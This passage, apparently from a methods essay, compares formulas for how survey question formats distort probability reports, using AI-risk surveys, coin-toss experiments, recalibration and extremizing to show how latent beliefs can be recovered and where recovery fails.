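Suleymanov shows that preferring entropy is equivalent to wanting a report close to equal shares. The person therefore balances the report's distance from the belief against its distance from the default. Suleymanov's divergence is large whenever a report gives substantial probability to something the person considers nearly impossible. Reporting 10 percent for a 0.1 percent belief adds 0.1 × ln(100), or about 0.46, which is large given that entropy with three outcomes can't exceed 1.10. If we instead measure both divergences from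 the belief and the default to the report, the best compromise is exactly the weighted average. These reversed divergences penalize reports that are too low for outcomes the person considers likely, and are much more tolerant of inflated reports for unlikely ones.

### Two formulas, one set of beliefs

In the earlier example of three effects of AI by 2050, an expert with λ = 0.7 might believe the chances are 10 percent for catastrophe, 30 for recoverable harm and 60 for neither. The weighted average multiplies each belief by 0.7 and adds 0.3 × 33.3 = 10 points for the default, so the reports are 17, 31 and 52 percent. The power rule instead uses 0.1^0.7 = 0.200, 0.3^0.7 = 0.431 and 0.6^0.7 = 0.699. Dividing each by their total, 1.329, gives reports of about 15, 32 and 53 percent. The table also shows an expert who gives catastrophe only a 0.1 percent chance.

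| Outcome | Belief (%) | Weighted average (%) | Power rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10 | 17 | 15 |
| Recoverable harm | 30 | 31 | 32 |
| Neither | 60 | 52 | 53 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |
| Recoverable harm | 39.9 | 37.9 | 42.6 |
| Neither | 60 | 52 | 56.7 |

For the first expert, the formulas differ by at most two percentage points, and no survey of AI experts is large enough to detect that reliably. For the second, the reported chance of catastrophe is about 16 times as high under the weighted average. The two experts' beliefs differ by a factor of 100, but under the weighted average they report 17 and 10 percent, which looks like a mild disagreement.

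A yes-or-no question shows where the formulas separate. The default is 50 percent and λ is still 0.7.

| Belief (%) | Weighted average (%) | Power rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 22.0 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 15.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 15.0 | 0.2 |

Near the default, the two formulas give almost the same reports. Under either one, raising a belief there by one percentage point raises the report by about 0.7 points, whatever the number of outcomes. Surveys whose answers cluster around equal shares therefore provide little evidence about which formula is right.

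When a belief is far from the default, the weighted average adds a constant to it, while the power rule multiplies it. The power rule still exaggerates small risks, turning a belief of 0.1 percent into a report eight times as high and a belief of 0.01 percent into one 16 times as high. But it preserves much of the difference between them, since a belief one-tenth as large gives a report about one-fifth as large.

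Because the formulas diverge, a λ estimated with one can't be used in the other. In the survey of college graduates described earlier, the median chance of extinction caused by AI was 2 percent when people answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million when a follow-up asked for odds. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the second number was their latent belief and that a pull toward 50 percent produced the first, λ would be 0.96 under the weighted average, which is hardly any pull, and 0.23 under the power rule, which is a very strong one.

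### Reports too low for the weighted average

Under the weighted average, no report can fall below (1 − λ)/n, which is 10 percent for three outcomes and λ = 0.7. If a respondent writes 2 percent, at least one of the weighted average, the value of λ and the assumed default must be wrong. The formula also limits high reports. With the same three outcomes and λ, someone who is certain of an outcome reports only 80 percent for it.

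A person's lowest report gives a quick check on λ. If the lowest report among n outcomes is m, λ must be at least 1 − n × m. For example, if the lowest report among three outcomes is 2 percent, λ must be at least 0.94.

To test this, an analyst needs a separate estimate of λ, such as one from a split-sample test on other outcomes with the same respondents. If that estimate is 0.7 and a sizable share of individual answers to a three-outcome question are far below 10 percent, a weighted average with a single λ is wrong. Rounding could explain answers of 8 or 9 percent, but not 1 percent. A weighted average could still hold if λ is higher for catastrophes, perhaps because people feel surer that these won't happen, but then an estimate of λ from other questions can't be applied to catastrophes.

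Some published AI forecasts are hard to reconcile with the weighted average. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 0.38 percent chance. The weighted average can produce a report that low or lower only if λ is above 0.99. So either the format had practically no influence on at least half of the superforecasters, or the weighted average is the wrong model for their answers. Under the power rule, the format could have had little influence or a lot. At λ = 0.7, for example, a superforecaster who believed the chance was 1 in 3,000 would report 0.37 percent.

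The inflation experiment by Becker and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, because moving the scale varied the default probability of deflation from 10 to 90 percent. The table compares the average reports with each formula's least-squares fit, using a single belief and a single λ.

| Default for deflation (%) | Average report (%) | Weighted average (%) | Log-odds formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
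| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 50 | 9 | 16 | 10 |
| 70 | 18 | 22 | 18 |
| 90 | 36 | 28 | 36 |

The weighted average misses by up to eight points, even with the belief in deflation set to zero. The best unrestricted straight line would need a negative belief. The log-odds formula, which uses the number of ranges that describe deflation, is off by at most about one point. But its λ is only about 0.3, which implies a much stronger pull than the other comparisons in that experiment suggested. Some of that pull may come from respondents learning from the scale. Five rounded averages from American consumers aren't enough to establish how AI experts answer, but they are a reason not to use the weighted average automatically when defaults or beliefs are extreme.

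### When one category is much broader than another

Surveys often list a specific outcome, such as human extinction, beside a broad one, such as "neither." Both the weighted average and the power rule give each listed outcome the same default probability, however much of the future it covers. They give different results when a survey splits the broad outcome in two.

If we split "neither" into two options that the first expert considers 30 percent likely each, the default falls from 33.3 to 25 percent. Under the weighted average, the reported probabilities of catastrophe and recoverable harm each fall by 2.5 points, to 14.5 and 28.5 percent. Under the power rule, each falls by about 11 percent of its value, to 13.4 and 28.9 percent. The models differ more for the expert who gives catastrophe 0.1 percent. The weighted average predicts that this expert's reported probability of catastrophe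 will fall from 10.1 to 7.6 percent, while the power rule predicts a fall from 0.64 to 0.57 percent.

A split-sample test could check whether the format pulls reports as the power rule describes. If it does, the ratio between the reports for catastrophe and recoverable harm should stay the same when the rest of the list changes. Suleymanov proves that a general version of this property, which he calls cyclical independence, must hold under any form of support theory. Under the weighted average, the ratio shifts, in this example from 0.55 to 0.51. Detecting such a small shift would take a very large sample, so it is better to compare a rare outcome with a common one and split the remainder into many parts.

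Respondents who mentally regroup the listed outcomes might start from 25 percent for each kind of harm and 50 percent for "neither." To account for this, the analyst can replace 1/n with those figures in the weighted average, change the counts in the log-odds formula, or replace equal shares with the respondent's own starting point in Suleymanov's model. Each fix requires knowing how respondents group the outcomes, which researchers seldom ask them.

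### When people differ

The calculations above describe one person, but published surveys mostly give means and medians. Under the weighted average, if everyone has the same λ, applying the formula to the mean belief gives the mean report, but this doesn't hold for the power rule. For example, if half of a group believes 0.1 percent and the other half 19.9 percent, the mean belief is 10 percent. On a yes-or-no question with λ = 0.7, their reports are 0.8 and 27.4 percent, with a mean of 14 percent. Applying the power rule to the mean belief would wrongly give 17.7 percent. Medians are safer for yes-or-no questions, because when everyone has the same λ, the person with the middle belief also gives the middle report.

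However, people are unlikely to share one λ, because Fox and Clemen found that the pull varies with knowledge, and Enke and Graeber found that it varies with doubt. If the best-informed experts also have the lowest estimates of catastrophe, then λ and belief vary together, and neither formula works on averages without information about individuals.

The weighted average can also match a group's mean without describing anyone in the group. If some people report their beliefs accurately and others give every option an equal share, the mean can be the same as if everyone had been pulled partway toward equal shares, just as it can when some people answer 50 to mean "I don't know." Low individual answers therefore count against the weighted average as a model of individuals, but not as a model of the group's mean.

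One person's λ may also change from question to question. Suleymanov's coin-toss data led him to allow a different λ for each list of outcomes, reasoning that people can be confident about a broad event and unsure about its parts. This could explain the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a specific event as more likely than a broader one that contains it. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause extinction, and a 4 percent chance that it will do so through loss of control. If λ is 0.7 for the extinction question and 0.6 for the loss-of-control question, the power rule gives reports of 11.3 and 12.9 percent, so the narrower event is reported as more likely. The slightly higher estimates for loss of control in the 2023 survey could have the same cause, if they weren't due to chance. A model with a separate λ for every question can fit almost anything,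 so an analyst has to justify any differences in advance.

### Which formula to use

The weighted average is a sensible choice for mean forecasts between about 20 and 80 percent, such as the chance of moderate AI progress by 2030. It is simple, it works on published means if λ is roughly constant, and it can account for the influence of earlier answers. The power rule would give nearly the same result.

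The power rule is the better starting point for individual forecasts of rare outcomes, because it allows the very low answers that many experts give. The log-odds formula suits questions that ask about a single event but are worded in a way that brings a longer list of possible outcomes to mind. On an ordinary yes-or-no question, it is identical to the power rule. The general form of support theory is most useful for predicting the direction of an effect, such as which way forecasts will shift if a survey describes one kind of disaster in more detail than another.

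Little evidence supports any of these formulas for probabilities as small as those in debates about extinction. At λ = 0.7, the power rule turns a belief of 1 in a million into a report of about 1 in 16,000. Few people are comfortable writing that as a percentage, so on a real survey they would probably round it to zero or up to 1 percent, and the rounding would matter more than the choice of formula.

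## Recovering latent beliefs from reports

Running the power rule backwards makes each belief proportional to the report raised to the power 1/λ:

belief in A = (report for A)^(1/λ) ÷ sum of (report)^(1/λ) over all listed outcomes.

Once λ is known, this takes a few seconds on a calculator. Finding λ is harder, because the answers to a single question contain no information about it.

### One forced split fits every λ

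Suppose a survey asks which country's developers will have the most capable AI system in 2035, and respondents divide 100 percent among China, the United States and any other country. Suppose also that they all believe the chances are 40, 50 and 10 percent, respectively, and all have a λ of 0.7. The power rule turns those beliefs into reports of 39.2, 45.9 and 14.9 percent. The analyst sees only the reports and has to guess λ.

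| Assumed λ | China (%) | United States (%) | Other country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 45.9 | 14.9 |
| 0.7 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 39.8 | 54.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 36.7 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

Each row is a set of beliefs that would produce exactly the same reports under that row's λ. Every other λ above zero, including values above 1, also has a matching set of beliefs. The reports rule out only λ = 0, which would have produced equal thirds. The analyst wants three numbers, two beliefs and λ, but the reports supply only two independent ones because the three answers must total 100.

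An accurate λ matters most for forecasts of unlikely outcomes, which are often the ones people care about in AI surveys. China's recovered probability barely changes across the table, while the probability for another country falls by a factor of ten.

### What a second format adds

Suppose a second random group answers a yes-or-no question about whether a country other than China or the United States will have the most capable system. Each row of the table implies a different answer: 14.9 percent if λ is 1, 17.7 percent if λ is 0.7, 19.8 percent if λ is 0.5 and 22.0 percent if λ is 0.3. If the second group answers 17.7 percent, then λ is 0.7 and the beliefs are 40, 50 and 10 percent.

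More generally, Suleymanov proves that if reports follow the power rule with one λ, an analyst who sees them under enough different partitions can work out both λ and the beliefs, unless every report is an equal share. The proof also provides a way to test the rule. In the example, no positive λ can bring the yes-or-no answer above about 24.5 percent, so an answer of 26 percent from the second group would have shown that the power rule with a single λ was wrong for these people.

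The estimate is sensitive to small errors, though. If the second group's average were two points too high by chance, the analyst would estimate λ at 0.5 and the belief at 6 percent instead of 10. The method also assumes that λ is the same for a forced split and a yes-or-no question, which is doubtful.

Suleymanov's version needs a weaker assumption, that λ is the same only across a set of yes-or-no questions, one for each outcome. In the example, the answers would be 43.0 percent for China, 50 for the United States and 17.7 for another country. They total 110.6 percent, or 111 if the analyst first rounds each to a whole number. Beliefs about exclusive and exhaustive outcomes should total 100, so the analyst looks for the λ that removes the excess.

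| Assumed λ | China (%) | United States (%) | Other country (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 50.0 | 17.7 | 110.6 |
| 0.9 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 15.3 | 107.5 |
| 0.8 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 104.0 |
| 0.7 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.6 | 38.4 | 50.0 | 7.2 | 95.5 |

The whole procedure is:

1. Ask a separate yes-or-no question about each outcome, and give another random group the forced split.
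2. Convert each yes-or-no answer to odds by dividing it by 100 minus itself. For 17.7 percent, the odds are 17.7/82.3, or 0.215.
3. Choose a trial value of λ and raise each of the odds to the power 1/λ. With λ = 0.7, 0.215 becomes 0.111.
4. Convert the results back to probabilities by dividing each by 1 plus itself. Odds of 0.111 are 10 percent.
5. Add up the probabilities and repeat with other values of λ until the total is 100.
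6. Put the recovered beliefs through the power rule to predict the forced split, and compare the prediction with what the other group reported.

Only the last step can show that the method fails, because steps 1 to 5 will usually find some λ. In the invented case, the prediction is necessarily perfect. With real data, the forced split may require a separate λ. A three-way split supplies two independent numbers, so the analyst can use one to estimate that λ and the other as a test.

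There must be at least three outcomes. With only two, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" total 100 percent under every λ, so the search cannot identify the right one. The search should also start from λ = 1 and move outward. When one outcome's answer is above 50 percent, the total falls below 100 percent as λ decreases, then rises back toward 100 as λ approaches zero. For example, if the beliefs were 60, 30 and 10 percent and the true λ was 0.7, a trial λ of 0.05 would give a total of 99.7 percent. Software that started near zero might stop there and return estimates in which everyone was practically certain of the leading outcome.

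A respondent who gets all three yes-or-no questions in a row may notice that they belong together and make the answers total 100. The procedure would then return a λ of exactly 1, however strongly the format had pulled the answers. Giving each question to a different group avoids this but takes more people, and chance differences between the groups affect the total. For example, if the three averages were 45, 50 and 20 instead of 43, 50 and 17.7, λ would be 0.58 and the belief for another country would be 8.5 percent.

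With the weighted average, λ can be solved for directly, without a search. For three outcomes, the yes-or-no answers should total 1.5 − 0.5λ, so a total of 1.106 gives a λ of 0.79 and beliefs of 41, 50 and 9 percent. An analyst who picked this formula by mistake would misestimate the beliefs by only a percentage point, but would have no way to notice, because the formula also predicts the forced split to within a point. The choice of formula would matter far more for rarer outcomes.

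Corrections based on the weighted average predate Suleymanov's method. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a simple one for decision analysts and reports preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. Prava and colleagues fitted their version to two sets of survey data and recommend using it to suggest corrections afterward.

### Ten tosses of a coin

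The best published trial of recovery under the power rule uses coin tosses. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin asked people about ten tosses of a fair coin and had them give probabilities for the number of heads. The true probabilities are easy to calculate, and the researchers used several formats:

- a forced split among all 11 possible numbers of heads, from 0 to 10
- a forced split among five ranges: 0–3, 4, 5, 6 and 7–10
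- a forced split among three ranges: 0–4, 5 and 6–10
- 11 yes-or-no questions, one for each number of heads

They ran the experiment first with 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh and then with 308 students at the University of California, Berkeley. Suleymanov reanalyzed both sets of answers. He took the true probabilities as the latent beliefs and found that the best single λ was about 0.23 at the food court and 0.69 among the students. The true chance of no heads is about 0.1 percent. The power rule turns that into a yes-or-no report of 0.8 percent with a λ of 0.69 and 17 percent with a λ of 0.23.

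After that, he used only the students' answers because the students were much better at reasoning about probability. Their single λ of 0.69 described the yes-or-no answers well, with a root-mean-square error (which gives large misses extra weight) of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 if he assumed no pull. But it barely helped with the 11-way split, and it made the fit for the five ranges worse, raising the error from 3.8 points to 4.5.

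He then recovered the students' beliefs from the 11 yes-or-no questions, using the method above. The beliefs totaled 100 percent at a λ of about 0.70. They were close to the true probabilities, except that the students overestimated the chances of exactly five heads and of extreme results such as zero or ten.

Suleymanov counts these exceptions in the method's favor, because earlier research had found both errors and neither comes from partition dependence. A correction that pushed answers toward the truth would have removed them. This reasoning seems right for five heads, but I am less sure about the extremes, where a pull somewhat stronger than the power rule allows, or a habit of writing 1 percent for anything tiny, would produce the same pattern.

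The three forced splits are better evidence because the recovery did not use them. The table shows how well the power rule fits each format when λ can differ between formats, first with the true probabilities as the beliefs and then with the recovered ones.

| Format | Best λ, true probabilities | Typical error (points) | Best λ, recovered beliefs | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-way split | 0.82 | 3.1 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
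| Five ranges | 2.17 | 2.0 | 1.39 | 1.4 |
| Three ranges | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.70 | 2.6 | 0.70 | 0 |

The error in the last row is zero only because the beliefs were recovered from those answers. In every other row, the recovered beliefs fit the students' reports better than the true probabilities did, and for the 11-way split they cut the error by more than half. So beliefs recovered from one format helped explain what students reported in others.

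The λ did not carry over to the forced splits. Suleymanov estimated a new one for each, and the estimates range from putting almost no weight on the belief to exaggerating it. With three ranges, students gave each nearly the same probability, although the true probabilities are 38, 25 and 38 percent. With five ranges, λ was 2.17, which corresponds to giving exactly five heads a probability of about 31 percent when the true figure is 25. Suleymanov suggests that students felt confident that five heads was the most likely result when four and six were listed separately, but saw little difference between the outcomes when four and six were grouped into broad ranges.

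An analyst who had only the three-range answers and used the λ of 0.70 from the yes-or-no questions would have recovered a belief of about 33 percent for five heads. That estimate is no better than the raw report, even though the λ came from the same sample and the same ten tosses.

### Borrowing λ for the economists' forecast

No one has estimated λ for AI experts, so anyone who wants to correct a published AI forecast has to borrow a value from another setting. For example, Karger and colleagues asked economists to divide 100 percent among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The average answers were 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent. The table inverts those averages under the power rule, using values of λ from the coin tosses, to illustrate how much the choice of λ matters. The results are not estimates of what economists believe.

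| Borrowed λ | Where it comes from | Slow (%) | Moderate (%) | Rapid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No correction | 38.6 | 47.4 | 14.0 |
| 0.7 | Students, yes-or-no questions | 38.8 | 52.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.23 | Food court, all formats | 28.9 | 70.7 | 0.35 |
| 2.17 | Students, five ranges | 36.7 | 40.3 | 23.0 |

Replacing the students' λ with the food court's lowers the chance of rapid progress from 1 in 11 to 1 in 280. It is fair to object that economists resemble Berkeley students more than shoppers. But the closest match in format is the students' three-range question, and its λ of 0.05 would put the chance at roughly 1 in 40 billion, which is too low to be believable.

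Using 0.7 in the calculation barely changes the survey's first key finding, the combined probability of moderate or rapid progress, which goes from 61.4 to 61.2 percent, but it lowers the probability of rapid progress by a third. Economists expect labor force participation to drop from 62 to 55 percent by 2050 if progress is rapid, so the case for preparing for that scenario depends heavily on how likely it is. A policy that helped only under rapid progress would have 40 times the expected benefit if the probability of rapid progress were 14 percent rather than 0.35 percent.

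Switching to the weighted average gives 5.7 percent for rapid progress at a λ of 0.7. At a λ of 0.23 it gives minus 51 percent, because under that formula a report of 14 percent is possible only if λ is at least 0.58. An impossible result is useful because it shows that the borrowed λ doesn't fit the report. The power rule never produces one, so a badly wrong λ can go unnoticed.

Inverting the average of people's reports adds another error. Suppose half the economists reported 4 percent for rapid progress, the other half reported 24 percent, and each divided the remaining probability equally between the other two scenarios. With a λ of 0.7, inverting each person's answers and then averaging gives 11 percent, while inverting the average report of 14 percent gives 9 percent. An analyst with access to individual answers should therefore invert first and then average, even if everyone shares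 the same λ.

### Recalibration on questions that have resolved

Another way to estimate λ is to wait for outcomes and compare them with the forecasts. If events that a group calls 20 percent likely happen 10 percent of the time, an analyst can adjust the group's later 20 percent forecasts to 10 percent. This is called recalibration, and it can use the same formula as recovery.

In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) did this with 2,365 forecasters and 166 yes-or-no questions about international politics. In their model, the log odds of a person's forecast equal the log odds of the best available forecast multiplied by a bias factor, plus random error. A factor between 0 and 1 moves forecasts toward 50 percent, exactly as λ does on a yes-or-no question under the power rule.

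Satopää and colleagues had the same problem as the analyst with one forced split. Doubling the bias factor and halving the log odds of the best forecast leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so the answers alone can't determine either. They used outcomes to solve this, whereas Suleymanov requires beliefs to total 100 percent. They provisionally set the factor to 1 for one group of forecasters, then rescaled everything to get the most accurate forecasts across questions whose answers they knew.

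To check the result, they repeatedly fitted the model to nine-tenths of the questions and scored its forecasts on the remaining tenth. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The recalibrated forecasts averaged 0.096, compared with 0.100 for a similar model without the bias factors or the rescaling and 0.111 for a moving average of the forecasts. The gain from recalibration itself was thus fairly modest.

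Recalibration, though, adjusts reports to match how often events happen, not to recover what people believe. Suppose a group believes an event has a 10 percent chance, and a yes-or-no format raises its reports to 17.7 percent. If such events happen 5 percent of the time, recalibration will change 17.7 to 5, which nobody in the group believed. If they happen 17.7 percent of the time, recalibration will leave the reports alone, because the group's overconfidence and the format's effect happen to cancel out. Either result should suit a policymaker who wants the best forecast, but it would mislead a researcher studying what AI experts believe.

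Recalibration also requires waiting for questions to resolve, which takes too long for forecasts about AI's long-run effects on humanity. An analyst could recalibrate on questions that resolve soon, such as next year's benchmark scores, and apply the same correction to the long-run ones. But this again means borrowing λ, this time from questions that experts probably find much easier.

Both methods must adjust answers of 0 and 100 percent, which have infinite log odds. Each of the 166 political questions received at least one of each. Satopää and colleagues changed them to 1 and 99 percent and found that the exact replacement made little difference. The choice matters more when the aim is to recover one person's belief in a rare event. With a λ of 0.7, replacing a zero with 1 percent gives a recovered belief of 0.14 percent, while replacing it with 2 percent gives 0.38 percent.

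### Extremizing pooled forecasts

Forecasting researchers often push a group's average forecast away from 50 percent, which they call extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

adjusted forecast = p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where p is the average forecast and a is usually above 1. If a equals 1/λ, this is exactly the inverted power rule for a yes-or-no question. With their illustrative value of 2.5, an average of 60 percent becomes 73 percent, and an average of 10 percent becomes 0.4 percent. In recovery, the same adjustment would imply a λ of 0.4.

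Baron and colleagues' reasons for extremizing are unrelated to the question's format. One is random error near the ends of the scale. If the right answer is 99 percent, a forecaster can be too high by only one point but too low by many, so errors pull the average toward the middle. They don't shift the median, since errors in each direction are equally common. But Baron and colleagues found that extremizing improved medians too, so random error could not be the whole explanation.

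The other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. A person with one strong piece of evidence may sensibly give a less extreme forecast, because evidence they haven't seen could point the other way. If many people say 60 percent based on different evidence, someone with all of it could justify a much higher number. Baron and colleagues say explicitly that they are not proposing a cognitive bias. The average will still be too cautious even if everyone reports an honest and well-judged belief.

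*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example with two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it, and gets heads. A forecaster who sees the flip should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips of that coin, and both landed heads, their combined forecast should be 4/5.

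The two forecasters report 2/3 in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from their answers whether to extremize. Moving from 2/3 to 4/5 requires a = 2. An analyst who mistook this for a correction of the format's pull would conclude that λ was 0.5, even though both forecasters had reported what they believed. AI researchers read many of the same papers and use the same models, so their evidence probably overlaps a good deal, which would be a reason to extremize their forecasts less than those of a group with more varied sources.

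It can make sense to recover each person's belief first and then extremize the group's average to get a better forecast, but this risks correcting for the pull twice. If an analyst finds that an a of 2.5 works best on raw reports, that number already includes a correction for the format's pull. With a λ of 0.7, undoing the pull accounts for a factor of 1.43, which leaves about 1.75 for the information that forecasters don't share. Applying the full 2.5 to recovered beliefs would therefore extremize the forecast too much. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on a forum about effective altruism, objects that extremizing introduces an extra number for the analyst to choose. The same objection applies to any recovery with a borrowed λ.

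Extremizing also assumes that 50 percent is the right point to push forecasts away from. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, consider forecasters who share a starting estimate of 70 percent. If their private evidence then lowers the average to 60 percent, the standard formula pushes the forecast back up.

Their solution is to ask each person for a forecast and a guess at the average of the others' forecasts, then fit a straight line that predicts the guesses from the forecasts. In their model, someone whose private evidence is uninformative expects the others' average to equal their own forecast, so the point on the line where guess and forecast are equal gives the shared starting estimate. The formula then pushes away from that estimate instead of from 50. They report that this improved calibration over several existing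 methods in 910 tasks with known answers, on subjects from science to the prices of artworks. The method is attractive for AI because it can find the starting estimate without resolved questions, but the analyst still has to decide how hard to push.

Forced splits have the same problem in a simpler form, because their default with three scenarios is 33.3 percent, not 50. The economists gave moderate progress 47.4 percent, which is well above that default but below 50, so extremizing it by itself, with an a of 1/0.7, lowers it to 46.3 percent. Inverting the power rule across all three scenarios with the same λ raises it to 52.1 percent. Extremizing each scenario separately also produces probabilities that total only 87 percent.

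## Checking when recovery fails

Running a reporting mapping backwards nearly always produces a number, even when the assumptions behind it are false, so an analyst needs other evidence that the number reflects what experts believe. Recovery can fail in six main ways. Most of them can be detected in the data, and the data often still support a weaker statement about what experts believe.

### The pull changes with the format

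In the coin-toss data, the best λ for the same students ranged from 0.05 to 2.17, depending on how the researchers grouped the outcomes. A λ from one question may therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same people and subject.

Merging two outcomes provides a simple check. Suppose respondents divide 100 percent among several effects of AI, and give accidental harm 1.5 times the probability they give catastrophe, and deliberate harm 0.8 times. A second random group sees the two kinds of harm as one merged outcome and gives it 1.4 times the probability of catastrophe. Suleymanov shows that no single λ can produce this pattern, because under the power rule with any positive λ, a merged outcome must have a higher probability relative to the same third outcome than either of its parts does.

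A conditional question provides another check. If λ is constant, reports follow the ordinary rule for updating on new evidence exactly when the underlying beliefs do. For example, someone might report 40 percent for slow AI progress, 45 for moderate and 15 for rapid. If then asked to suppose that rapid progress won't happen, they should report 47 percent for slow and 53 for moderate, which keeps the ratio of 40 to 45. An answer of 50 and 50 would suggest that λ fell when the list got shorter, though rounding could also explain it.

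If λ does vary, the analyst can still use the order of a person's answers, which matches the order of their beliefs under any positive λ. If λ is also no higher than 1, the highest answer is a lower limit on the person's belief in that outcome, and the lowest answer is an upper limit on their belief in that one. The person in the example would believe moderate progress is at least 45 percent likely and rapid progress at most 15 percent likely. Their belief in slow progress could be above or below their answer. A λ above 1, like the one for the five coin-toss ranges, reverses these limits but not the order.

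Suleymanov also sketches a way to constrain λ. A person might find several sets of probabilities plausible. The value of λ would be 1 if those sets agreed about the listed outcomes and 0 if they disagreed as much as possible. He leaves the details to future research, so for now an analyst has to estimate λ separately for each format.

### Two people with the same belief

Suppose two experts believe an event has a 5 percent chance, and their answers to a yes-or-no question follow the power rule. One has a λ of 1 and the other a λ of 0.3. The analyst doesn't know their individual values and uses the average, 0.65, for both.

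| | Belief (%) | Own λ | Report (%) | Belief recovered with λ = 0.65 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Expert B | 5 | 0.3 | 29.2 | 20.4 |
| Average | 5 | 0.65 | 17.1 | 10.8 |

Inverting each answer and then averaging gives 10.8 percent. Inverting the average report of 17.1 percent gives 8.1 percent. Both are wrong, but the second, cruder method comes closer here. Inverting before averaging works better when everyone has the same λ. The recovered beliefs also differ by a factor of almost 20, even though the experts agree completely.

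The same two reports could come from people who feel no pull and really believe 5 and 29 percent. This is a problem for published surveys, where answers usually vary widely. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the middle half of economists' probabilities for slow progress ranged from 17 to 60 percent. Some of that spread is presumably disagreement about AI, and some may come from differences in λ.

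Recovery may fail if people who express more doubt about their answers also give answers closer to the default, as Enke and Graeber found with probability puzzles. It may also fail if the same people stay close to the default across questions on different subjects. In either case, the analyst should estimate λ separately for groups with different levels of doubt, or not invert at all.

When λ differs from person to person, counts of experts are safer to use than averages. On a yes-or-no question, an expert whose belief is above 50 percent will report a number above 50 for any positive λ, so the share of experts who think an event is more likely than not doesn't depend on anyone's λ. The same is true of the share who rank a given scenario first in a forced split. Neither count measures how confident the experts are.

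### Answers of 0, 100 and 1/n

Suleymanov's model assumes that people give every outcome some probability, so nobody would report exactly zero. Real respondents do, usually because they round. On a scale of whole percentages, a 0 means the unrounded answer was below 0.5 percent. As long as λ is at most 1, the belief is also below 0.5 percent, but the 0 doesn't show how far below.

An answer of 50 percent to a yes-or-no question has the opposite problem, because if the pull toward the default is complete, someone with any belief could give that answer. Equal shares in a forced split are just as ambiguous. A single answer of 1/n is more useful when the other answers are unequal. For example, if someone reports 50, 33 and 17 percent and λ is 0.7, the recovered beliefs are about 57, 31 and 12 percent, so only the middle answer stays close to its reported value.

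Whether answers of 0 or 50 distort the group's forecast more depends on the kind of average used. Suppose 20 percent of respondents write 0 and another 20 percent write 50. The people who wrote 0 can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the group's mean belief. Those who wrote 50 can add anything from 0 to 20 points if the analyst can't rule out that the question format pulled them to 50 whatever they believed. But some analysts average log odds instead of probabilities, and then the value substituted for each zero matters a great deal. Using 0.01 percent instead of 0.5 percent would more than halve the group's odds.

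Coarse rounding creates a milder version of the same problem. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the LEAP panel answered 20 percent for rapid progress, with quartiles of 10 and 30. If many people round to the nearest ten, a report of 10 could stand for anything from 5 to 15, a threefold range. With a λ of 0.7 and the remaining probability divided equally between the other two scenarios, the recovered belief could be anywhere from 2 to 10 percent, a fivefold range.

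Default answers show up as spikes in a histogram. The analyst can set them aside, estimate the beliefs behind the remaining answers, and then show how far the mean would move if everyone in each spike held the lowest or the highest belief their answer allows. If that range is wide, the analyst should report it as the result.

### The list changes the thinking

Respondents may have learned something from the inflation ranges instead of merely being swayed by them. Asking everyone the same follow-up question can help reveal such learning. If respondents did learn, their raw answers are a better guide than the corrected ones to what they believe after reading the ranges.

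Regrouping is harder to notice. Consider an expert with a λ of 0.7 who believes slow progress has a 40 percent chance, moderate progress 50 percent and rapid progress 10 percent. The question lists all three scenarios, but the expert first considers only whether progress will be rapid, and so reports 17.7 percent for rapid. The expert then divides the remaining 82.3 percent between the other two. An analyst who assumes that the expert weighed three scenarios together will recover a belief of 13 percent for rapid progress instead of 10 percent.

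That error is small, but regrouping can also invalidate a split-sample test. This expert compares only "rapid" with "not rapid," so they would report 17.7 percent for rapid progress whether the form listed three scenarios or six. The analyst would see no change and conclude that the format had no influence, even though it raised the answer by almost eight points.

Suleymanov's explanation of the conjunction fallacy gives some reason to expect this. He suggests that people weigh each event against its opposite because keeping all the combinations in mind is harder. Experts who have just read several pages of scenarios may simplify in the same way. Asking a few of them to think aloud would help show whether they do. Without that, the analyst can repeat the recovery under two or three plausible groupings. If the results are as close as 10 and 13 percent, the grouping doesn't matter much for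 most purposes.

### When there may be no belief to recover

Some respondents may have no settled belief to recover, a ​possibility that Andre, Chopra and colleagues raise about economic expectations. If people form a belief only when asked, the question format helps create it, and correcting for the format yields a belief that no respondent held.

One reply is that the latent belief can be useful even if it doesn't exist in anyone's mind. If an analyst can infer it from some formats and use it to predict answers in another, it captures something stable about how these people respond. The coin-toss study offers some support, since the recovered beliefs helped explain answers in other formats.

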